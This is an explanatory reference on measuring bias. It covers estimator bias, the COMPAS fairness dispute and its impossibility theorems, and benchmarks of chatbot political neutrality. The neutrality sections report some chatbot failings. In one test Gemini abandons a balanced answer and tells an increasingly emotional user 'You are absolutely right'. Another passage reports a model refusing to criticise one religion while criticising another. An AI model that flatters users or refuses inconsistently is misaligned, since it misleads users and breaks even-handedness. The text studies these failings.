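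Suppose a machine prints either 0 or 2, with equal chances. Its average is 1, and its variance, meaning the average squared distance from that average, is 1. A statistician who doesn't know this estimates the variance from two readings by adding up their squared distances from their own average and dividing by the number of readings minus one, here 1. This standard method is unbiased. The table compares it with two alternatives.

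| Readings | Divide by one | Square root of that estimate | Divide by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| True value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the statistician wants the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The square root of the unbiased variance estimate averages 0.71, below the true value of 1. An unbiased but uncertain estimate becomes biased in this way whenever someone converts it to a scale that isn't a straight-line function of the first. If a square field has sides of 100 metres and a surveyor's estimates of the side are 90 or 110 metres, equally often, the estimates are unbiased. But the areas calculated from them average 10,100 square metres, while the true area is 10,000. A request for an unbiased measurement of the field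 therefore has to specify length or area.

The last column of the table is biased, since its average is only half the true variance, yet it is closer to the truth overall. The unbiased estimate is always wrong by exactly 1, so its average squared error is 1. The biased one is wrong by 1 half the time and exactly right the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. Statisticians split this error into two parts:

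average squared error = bias² + variance of the estimates

The unbiased method has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 1, while both are 0.25 for the biased method. Accepting some bias reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a more surprising case. Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, with random errors of variance 1. The measurements are unbiased, and their total expected squared error is 10. James and Stein multiplied every measurement by 1 − 8/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared measurements, which usually pulls them towards zero. They proved that this lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true values are. If all ten are zero, the total falls from 10 to 2. If they are far from zero, the improvement is tiny. A similar formula works for three or more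 quantities.

The formula reduces the total error, but it can increase the error for any one quantity. If nine true values are near zero and one is large, it will tend to underestimate the large one. A school that used this method to estimate its pupils' abilities would make smaller errors overall, but might underrate its most unusual pupil. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the school cares more about the whole class or about each child. The school also has to choose what value to pull the estimates towards.

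Waters and Honenberger caution that accepting more bias helps only if the bias is suitable, because an unsuitable one adds more error than it removes. They also regard the benefit as instrumental, since a method with less bias and equally low variance would generally be better.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Several precise standards can conflict, as they did in a public argument over the COMPAS risk scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Its tables give these results for 3,696 black and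 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the last two rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the second row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants.

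ProPublica and Northpointe both had the arithmetic right, but they were answering different people's questions. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to wrongly predict that they will. ProPublica argued in its reply to Northpointe that a test can look unbiased to the judges who use it but very different to the people it wrongly classifies.

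The figures also depend on earlier choices. ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the base rates will exaggerate the difference in behaviour. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still held.

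Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for higher risk too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates were still unequal at higher cut-offs and showed why.

### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity, an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

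- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program doesn't flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. These must be 70 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 150 of them wrongly. Since 500 people don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 30 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the program flags 210 of them. It flags 300 people in all, 90 of them wrongly. Since 700 people don't reoffend, the false positive rate is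 about 13 percent.

The program's flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in the first group who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Its designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the identity implies that the program would then miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders.

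Chouldechova also works out how unequal error rates can affect people's sentences. If a court gives one year to everyone with a low-risk score and three years to everyone with a higher-risk score, then among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is two years multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts. If the court instead used high scores to offer help, such as drug treatment, the same errors would give more black defendants help they didn't need. The error rates are the same in both cases, but they seem much more objectionable in the first.

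Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about probabilities, before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out not to reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

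All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals the base rate:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, both equations can hold only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The program must then predict perfectly, giving every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

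The theorem applies to judges and doctors as much as to software, because it doesn't matter how anyone arrives at the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the two exceptions, someone can always make a natural objection that the scores are biased. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the conflict from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them.

If "COMPAS is unbiased" means that the program meets all these standards at once, the claim therefore fails the second condition of this reference's working test, because no realistic program could meet them all. The claim "A higher-risk score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, to within five percentage points" meets all three conditions, and ProPublica's own table shows that it is true of COMPAS.

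### Replies to the impossibility results

Some philosophers reply that the conflict matters less than it seems because not every criterion is a requirement of fairness. Brian Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin, and a program that reads each coin's true chance of landing heads and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In a simple version, ten people in room A have coins with a 90 percent chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10 percent chance. Room B also has two groups of ten, with chances of 60 and 40 percent. The expected result in each room is ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. Among people whose coins land tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for about one in ten in room A and four in ten in room B. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't show unfairness, because the program treats everyone alike and uses the only relevant fact about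 them.

A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that this argument doesn't cover most automated decision systems in use today, and that equal error rates may even be necessary for some of them. One difference is that courts have no label showing a defendant's true chance of reoffending, so they have to estimate it from records and questionnaires, which may be less informative about some groups than others.

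Hedden's argument doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* contends that fairness doesn't require calibration either. People don't usually think that a lack of calibration makes an employer's hiring decisions unfair, and it is hard to see why an algorithm's decisions should be judged differently.

The choice of criterion may instead depend on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. For detention it suggests equal false positive rates, because each false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor interprets, calibration matters most. These suggestions are sensible, but like the cut-off for a medical test, they depend on views about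 which mistakes are worse. They also don't settle the COMPAS dispute, since a court may use one score both to detain people and to inform a judge.

A court can try to soften the conflict by using a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 makes its false positive rate 26.9 percent, level with the first group's, and its false negative rate 26.6 percent. By Chouldechova's identity, only about 54 percent of the people flagged in the second group would then be true positives, compared with about 73 percent in the first. Two people with the same score could also be treated differently because of their group.

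*On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a calibrated program can equalise one kind of error between groups, such as false negatives, but can do no better than an existing program that replaces some of its predictions at random. The program makes the groups more equal by discarding information about some people, which is hard to justify to a defendant whose accurate low score it has discarded.

Base rates may change if people respond to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even when the groups face different costs and the evidence about them differs. Chouldechova's identity still holds, so the rule must equalize the groups' base rates unless it flags nobody wrongly. A tax authority whose audits deter cheating may be able to do this, but a hospital is much less likely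 to, because people can't respond to a test by choosing not to have the disease.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend approximate fairness. They report that Bell and colleagues studied 18 real data sets and found many models with only small differences between groups on several conflicting measures. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that near-fairness on all three of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How close to equal or perfect these must be depends on the margin of unfairness people will accept.

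Dai and Xiao also ask whether such conflicts make fairness an ill-defined goal. They argue that developers should keep the conflicting measures and state how much inconsistency is acceptable. Each measure represents what some people mean by fairness, so dropping one leaves their view out of the evaluation. For COMPAS, suppose both groups had the overall error rates that ProPublica found, 32 percent for false positives and 37 percent for false negatives. With the base rates in ProPublica's table, a higher-risk score would be correct for about 67 percent of the black defendants who received one and 56 percent of the white defendants who did. A court that accepts this 11-point gap has a target its suppliers can meet, but it can't determine from the data whether to accept a gap at all.

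## Measuring political neutrality in chatbots

Researchers could compare COMPAS scores with later arrests, but no later event shows whether a chatbot's answer about gun control was neutral. Anyone who tests a chatbot for neutrality therefore has to decide which questions to ask, what a perfect answer would look like, and who should grade the replies. Developers, journalists and academics have made these choices so differently that a model can come first on one test and last on another.

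### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", the charged conservative one includes a claim that the country is being invaded, and the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

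A grader (a model or person that scores answers against a written rubric) then looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side in coverage where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

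GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what its Model Spec requires, and used them to check the grader. Even these answers did not score zero for bias, so either the company's own examples of objectivity are slightly biased or the grader penalises some things that aren't bias.

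A percentage reduction in a score is hard to interpret when the scale has no true zero. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10 degrees, because 0 degrees Celsius doesn't mean an absence of heat. Suppose an older model scores 0.10, a newer one scores 0.07 and the reference answers score 0.04. The newer model's score is 30 percent lower than the older one's, but it is half as far from the reference answers' score.

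The rubric also relies on the Model Spec's criteria for justified refusals and on the grader's judgment of which viewpoints are legitimate. A low score therefore shows that a model follows OpenAI's rules as GPT-5 thinking applies them. This is useful to OpenAI, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the rules favour one party.

Charged liberal questions moved the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more easily swayed by liberal questions, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. To tell which, the company would need a measure of provocation that both sides accept.

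OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most people's questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were about politics, the same figure would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of political responses.

### Requests in pairs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids part of the problem by comparing each model with itself. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers one topic from opposing sides, such as a request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.

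Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. But the Claude models ran with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) later reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

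A model could get a perfect score by writing equally effective propaganda for everyone who asks. Anthropic therefore also measured how often replies acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1's replies did so 46 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5's did so 35 percent of the time. The ideal figure is unclear, since someone who asks for an evaluation of the evidence probably wants the counterarguments, but someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not.

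Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed about the even-handedness of individual pairs 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. Graders will often agree by chance when most pairs pass, which makes these figures less impressive. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, such as one that only said the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both replies were helpful but one argued more persuasively. Claude gave such pairs failing grades. Both graders had the same rubric and replies, so they must have interpreted "even-handed" differently.

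*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models, using Anthropic's public set of paired requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 90, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53. The paper also introduced its own test. In one example, a leading model asked to criticise Christianity gave a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular practices and movements instead.

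Phan and colleagues' test gives each model one score for using similar rhetoric on both sides and another for being directly helpful. A model that hedges everything scores well on rhetoric but badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts whatever slant the user wants gets the opposite result. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the rhetoric score rose and the helpfulness score fell by about as much.

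Paired tests avoid having to locate the political centre, but someone still has to decide which requests are counterparts. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. A historian who thought one of these presidents had a much better record would do badly on the test, even if the evidence supported that view.

### The effect of a 30-word limit

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it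 built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that 40 percent of Grok 4.3's answers were left-only, 33 percent were right-only and 27 percent were two-sided. Grok looks fairly balanced on average, but nearly three-quarters of its answers gave only one side, so someone who asks it a single question will probably get a one-sided answer.

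The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing these conditions in stages. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
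| Same, with fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

With the Post's full instructions, the rerun gave 38 percent for Claude and a result similar to the Post's for GPT-5.5, so the later drops don't come from a failure to reproduce the original test.

Lifting the thirty-word limit helped, which isn't surprising, because thirty words leave little room for two arguments. The effect of the other instructions is harder to explain. In further runs, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the reading level, although neither instruction mentions politics. This is perhaps because the word "essay" encourages a one-sided argument, but the difference was within the margin of error.

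The last row depends on which questions count as fringe. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the answer labelled left-leaning and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the one labelled right-leaning. This rule removed 11 of the 30 questions, including one about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. That removal seems right. Most Republicans don't support such conquests either, so opposing them doesn't indicate a left-wing slant. The Decoder notes that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour of conquest, and this counted as balance.

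The rule is also open to objections. There is no obvious reason to set the cut-off at 30 percent rather than 20 or 40, and a different choice could have changed the result considerably, because GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to the removed questions about 65 percent of the time. Under the rule, a question counts as open whenever enough people in each party take opposite sides. If 30 percent of Republicans denied that people are warming the climate, the question would stay in and an accurate answer would count as left-only. The rule also doesn't screen for loaded wording. One question offered a choice between government control of college classes and academic freedom.

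The critic then had newer models grade the remaining answers more strictly. GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81 percent of the time, yet 73 percent of its answers showed at least some preference for the left. Claude always presented both sides, but about 30 percent of its answers showed a preference for the left. Both measurements cover the same answers, so the difference between them must come from how bias is defined.

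People and models can still agree about what an answer contains. One of the grading models matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases. The claim that an answer includes an argument from each side therefore comes close to meeting the third condition of this reference's working test, which requires competent measurers to reach the same verdict. But measurers who agree that an answer includes both arguments can still disagree about whether it is neutral.

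### Role-play and long arguments

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests which values models express under pressure. It puts eight models through 20 role-plays on subjects such as joining a union. Each role-play has four stages, in which the model gives its first reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, says what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and explains what it sacrificed and why.

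Three models rated the replies from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five classed as liberal and five as conservative. Two of the three, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also being tested. To get an overall score, Khetan and Khetan subtracted 10 from each rating, multiplied the difference by a weight and added up the results. Liberal traits have positive weights and conservative traits have negative ones, so the total runs from −100 on the right to 100 on the left. Seven of the eight models scored on the left, and Grok scored on the right.

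However, a deliberately balanced reply scored 15.5 instead of 0. The weights probably explain much of this. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as liberal, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as conservative, with a weight of −1. Suppose a reply gets 20 for nuance, 0 for certainty and 10 for everything else, as a careful summary of both sides might. Its overall score is

10 × 0.875 + (−10) × (−1) = 18.75

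The reply counts as left-leaning although it supports no left-wing policy.

The choice of zero point can also reverse the ranking. In one set of results, Claude's average is 24.8 and Grok's is −7.8, so Grok is closer to zero. But Claude is closer to the balanced reply, at 9.3 points away compared with Grok's 23.3. The paper also prints a second set of results, with 27.6 for Claude and −17.8 for Grok, so its exact figures should be treated with caution.

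The three graders agreed closely with one another, including about the balanced reply. As with Regnault's thermometers, instruments that agree may share an error.

A role-play that demands a decision also rules out neutrality. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's tendencies from those of the character it plays. The overall scores don't show how much the results vary between issues. All eight models supported letting speakers with "extreme views" give a talk, but none clearly supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

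The company Vetto tested whether models stay neutral when a user keeps arguing. Vetto calls the test an election benchmark, although only three of its 54 scenarios concern a particular election. A separate AI model played a user with strong views in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. The users' economic positions were spread evenly from left to right, and their social positions from progressive to traditional. Four graders, each from a different AI company, then checked whether the chatbot had adopted the user's loaded language, offered its own opinion or abandoned its position without new evidence. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the checks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 57, Claude Fable 5 passed 55, GPT-5.5 passed 34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 30.

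In one conversation, a nurse wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first answered that both sides could point to different figures. By its twelfth turn, its answer was "You are absolutely right", although the nurse had only become more emotional.

The method holds up fairly well. The simulated user didn't know the rubric, and all four graders ranked the models in the same order, though they were unanimous on only 55 to 66 percent of verdicts. But the stability check compares a model's last position with its first, so a model can pass it by being slanted throughout. A model can also score high without being equally firm with all users. Grok passed 80 percent of checks with users on the economic left and 66 percent with users on the economic right. In one election conversation, a user demanded that Grok choose between two Brazilian candidates,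 and it named Flávio Bolsonaro.

### Different models or different definitions

The table ranks four companies' models on each test, with the version in brackets. The test in OpenAI's 2025 post is missing because it covered only OpenAI's own models.

| Measure | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed pairs, Anthropic | 1st, 97% (2.5 Pro) | 4th, 89% (GPT-5) | 3rd, 95% (Opus 4.1) | 2nd, 96% (Grok 4) |
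| Even-handed pairs, Phan and colleagues | 1st, 91% (3.1 Pro) | 2nd, 90% (GPT-5.5) | No figure | 3rd, 53% (Grok 4.3) |
| Two-sided short answers, Washington Post | 1st, 93% (3.1 Pro) | 4th, 17% (GPT-5.5) | 2nd, 57% (Opus 4.8) | 3rd, 27% (Grok 4.3) |
| Neutral under pressure, Vetto | 4th, 30% (3.1 Pro) | 3rd, 34% (GPT-5.5) | 2nd, 57% (Opus 4.8) | 1st, 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Distance from zero, Khetan and Khetan (two sets of results) | 28 or 14 (3.1 Flash-Lite) | 29 or 24 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 25 or 28 (3.7 Sonnet) | 8 or 18 (Grok 4.1) |

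Phan and colleagues, the Post and Vetto all tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, so version differences can't explain the most striking disagreement. On even-handed pairs, Gemini ranked first, GPT second and Grok third, while under sustained pressure the order was reversed. The ranking changed because the tests used different definitions of neutrality and different kinds of conversation.

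The results agree better where the tests measure similar things. One of Vetto's checks tests whether a model covers each option in comparable depth when a user asks for a comparison, which is close to the idea behind paired prompts. All five models passed it 85 to 96 percent of the time. They differed most on keeping their own opinions out of the conversation, where pass rates ranged from 7 to 71 percent.

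Scores also vary between versions of the same chatbot. On their own test, Phan and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast an average of 67.5 percent, the best of any commercial model, and Grok 4.3 an average of 48.4 percent, the worst. Both models took the same test with the same grader, so they do differ by this measure. The fall from 96 percent for Grok 4 to 53 percent for Grok 4.3 on even-handed pairs is harder to interpret because both the model and the grader changed.

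The wording of a definition can by itself change how a chatbot rates bias. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) had GPT-4o rate the same 60 news articles under different definitions of bias. For political bias, the largest gap between definitions was about 0.9 points on the rating scale, about four times the variation when GPT-4o repeated a rating under one definition. A gap that size could move the same text from "slightly biased" to "biased".

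### Where the middle is

A chatbot can be politically neutral only relative to some baseline. The usual candidates are the midpoint between the main parties, the balance of public opinion, the view of experts, and equal space for each side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, distinguish questions about values, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", from factual ones, such as "is climate change occurring?" How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the kind of question.

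Suppose a user asks whether the climate is changing, in a country where one of the two main parties accepts that it is, the other denies it, and 70 percent of the public accepts it. A model that follows experts would say yes and give the evidence, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree. A model that aims for the midpoint between the parties would have to say that the climate may or may not be changing. One that follows public opinion would give the doubters 30 percent of the space, and one that gives both sides equal space would give them half.

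The expert baseline is clearly the best one here, because the temperature record doesn't depend on what voters or parties think. But a test that rewards including arguments from both sides would mark the accurate answer as one-sided. To pass a paired test, a model would have to write an essay for each view with equally strong evidence, which it could do only by weakening the true case or inventing support for the false one.

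A question about whether to have a carbon tax is different, and each of the four baselines runs into trouble:

- **Parties.** If one party proposes $60 a tonne and the other proposes nothing, the midpoint is $30, which neither may want. If the first party raises its demand to $120, the midpoint becomes $60, although nothing has changed about the climate or the economy.
- **The public.** A poll that mentions higher fuel prices may produce a different majority from one that mentions a rebate. The answer also depends on whether the public is that of Texas, the United States or the world.
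- **Experts.** Economists can estimate how much a tax would cut emissions and who would pay it. They have no special authority on how much people today should give up for people in 2100.
- **Equal space.** With two positions, "tax" and "no tax", each side gets half. With three, "tax", "regulate instead" and "do nothing", two-thirds of the answer goes to people who want the government to act.

Someone who wants to know what is likely to pass in Congress may reasonably start from the parties' positions, and someone who wants to know what a tax would do should start from economists' estimates. The word "neutral" doesn't specify which baseline to use, though the user's purpose can favour one.

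Published tests use different baselines, often without defending them. The Decoder compares models with public opinion, pointing out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty although most Americans have long supported it. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compares models with Sweden's parliamentary parties. Before the country's election, researchers had six models generate roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. A model in the middle in Sweden may well be on the left in the United States, and would then have to change its answers to be in the middle in both countries.

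Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, use a baseline that doesn't depend on a chatbot's answers. They hold that a fair model should give equal probability to texts from all political groups. Across ten models and 37 languages, they found that texts by far-right and nationalist parties had lower probabilities than those by social democrats. Their test usefully has a definite zero point, and its results correlate with how well models translate. But a party's texts might also be improbable because it uses unusual phrases, and a model could assign a manifesto low probability and still summarise it fairly.

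### What users receive

The tests above mostly start from a blank conversation, but ChatGPT can remember earlier ones. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms. Each person asked the questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI graders rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to 3 (favoring the Republican side), with no information about whether memory was on.

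Chatbot memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This small effect came mainly from what the answers emphasised. A test of average slant could easily miss it, because if equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans receive answers tilted equally towards their own party, the average tilt is zero.

Two weeks earlier, Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) had reported a much blunter test. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT made an outright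 recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting.

These results are compatible because one covers how a model answers when a user rules out neutrality, and the other covers the answers people received when they hadn't ruled it out. OpenAI's Model Spec lets a model take a side when a user explicitly asks, so a forced choice doesn't necessarily break that rule. But the choice does reveal a preference that could influence other answers less obviously.

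Some tests combine different faults into one figure. In a study by Forum AI, chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed only on bias or sources, but the total doesn't show how many were biased. Correcting false dates, for example, might lower the rate without making any answer more neutral.

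*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat countries even-handedly. It takes more care to separate political differences from ordinary variation, by comparing each model's results on the main pairs with its results on control pairs. Two Qwen models had the largest gaps. The gaps shrank substantially when pairs with refusals or rejected premises were excluded, which means that much of the unevenness was in which scenarios the models would discuss at all.

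### What a rough measure can do

A measure can be useful even if its zero point is inexact. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. Khetan and Khetan's graders gave a clearly left-leaning reply an average of 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one an average of −62.3. Their balanced reply scored off centre, but far from both. Llama 4 scored 66 percent on Anthropic's pairs while four other models scored at least 94, a gap that is also hard to attribute to the choice of definition.

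Large differences seem to persist when the rubric changes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave AI graders an eight-part definition of neutrality for judging encyclopedia articles, then repeated the exercise without it on 100 pairs of articles. The verdicts hardly changed. The graders evidently share a rough idea of what slanted writing looks like, as most readers do, even if they would disagree about exactly where it begins.

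Political quizzes can also track changes in a chatbot's leaning, even though their midpoints are fairly arbitrary, because an error in the midpoint would affect earlier and later scores alike. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used such quizzes and found that Grok was the only chatbot that had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington.

Phan and colleagues make the stronger claim that covert political bias is a problem with "well-defined targets and cheaply measurable outputs". They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, and its average score on their test rose from 36 to 78 percent. Its score on Anthropic's paired requests, which were worded quite differently from the training prompts, rose from 82 to 98 percent. One company's model graded the training and another's graded the final results, so the small model had probably not just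 learned to give answers that a particular grader scores highly.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce slant by training. But for half of the training, the target was the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for each topic. That target is well defined only after someone has chosen the two answers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if those answers were lopsided, the trained model would learn a lopsided idea of balance. They add that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus, and suggest that developers might prefer to follow the views of a citizens' assembly.

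By the working test, "with this rubric and these graders, the model treated both sides comparably in 95 percent of these 1,350 pairs" is a reasonable target if its margin of error covers disagreements between graders. "The model is 95 percent neutral" fails the test because a different rubric could give the same model 30 percent. When a company publishes its prompts and rubric, as Anthropic did, critics can at least see which claim it tested.

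To track progress, developers also have to keep the prompts and the grader fixed, which gets harder as models improve. Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent in 2025 and 95 and 96 percent in 2026, but Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by somewhat more than the reported margins. A one-point rise is therefore weak evidence that the newer models are more even-handed. Harder prompt pairs would leave more room for improvement, but their scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

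## Neutrality as a matter of degree

A developer who can't make a chatbot perfectly neutral may still want it to be more neutral than the last one. That goal makes sense only if neutrality comes in degrees. Political philosophers have long debated whether it does, mostly when writing about the state, because it makes laws for people with different religions and ideas of a good life.

### The neutral state

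In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of procedure means justifying decisions without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. Neutrality of aim means not trying to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a person's whole view of life and of right and wrong) over another. Neutrality of effect means that the state's actions don't help any doctrine gain followers at the expense of others.

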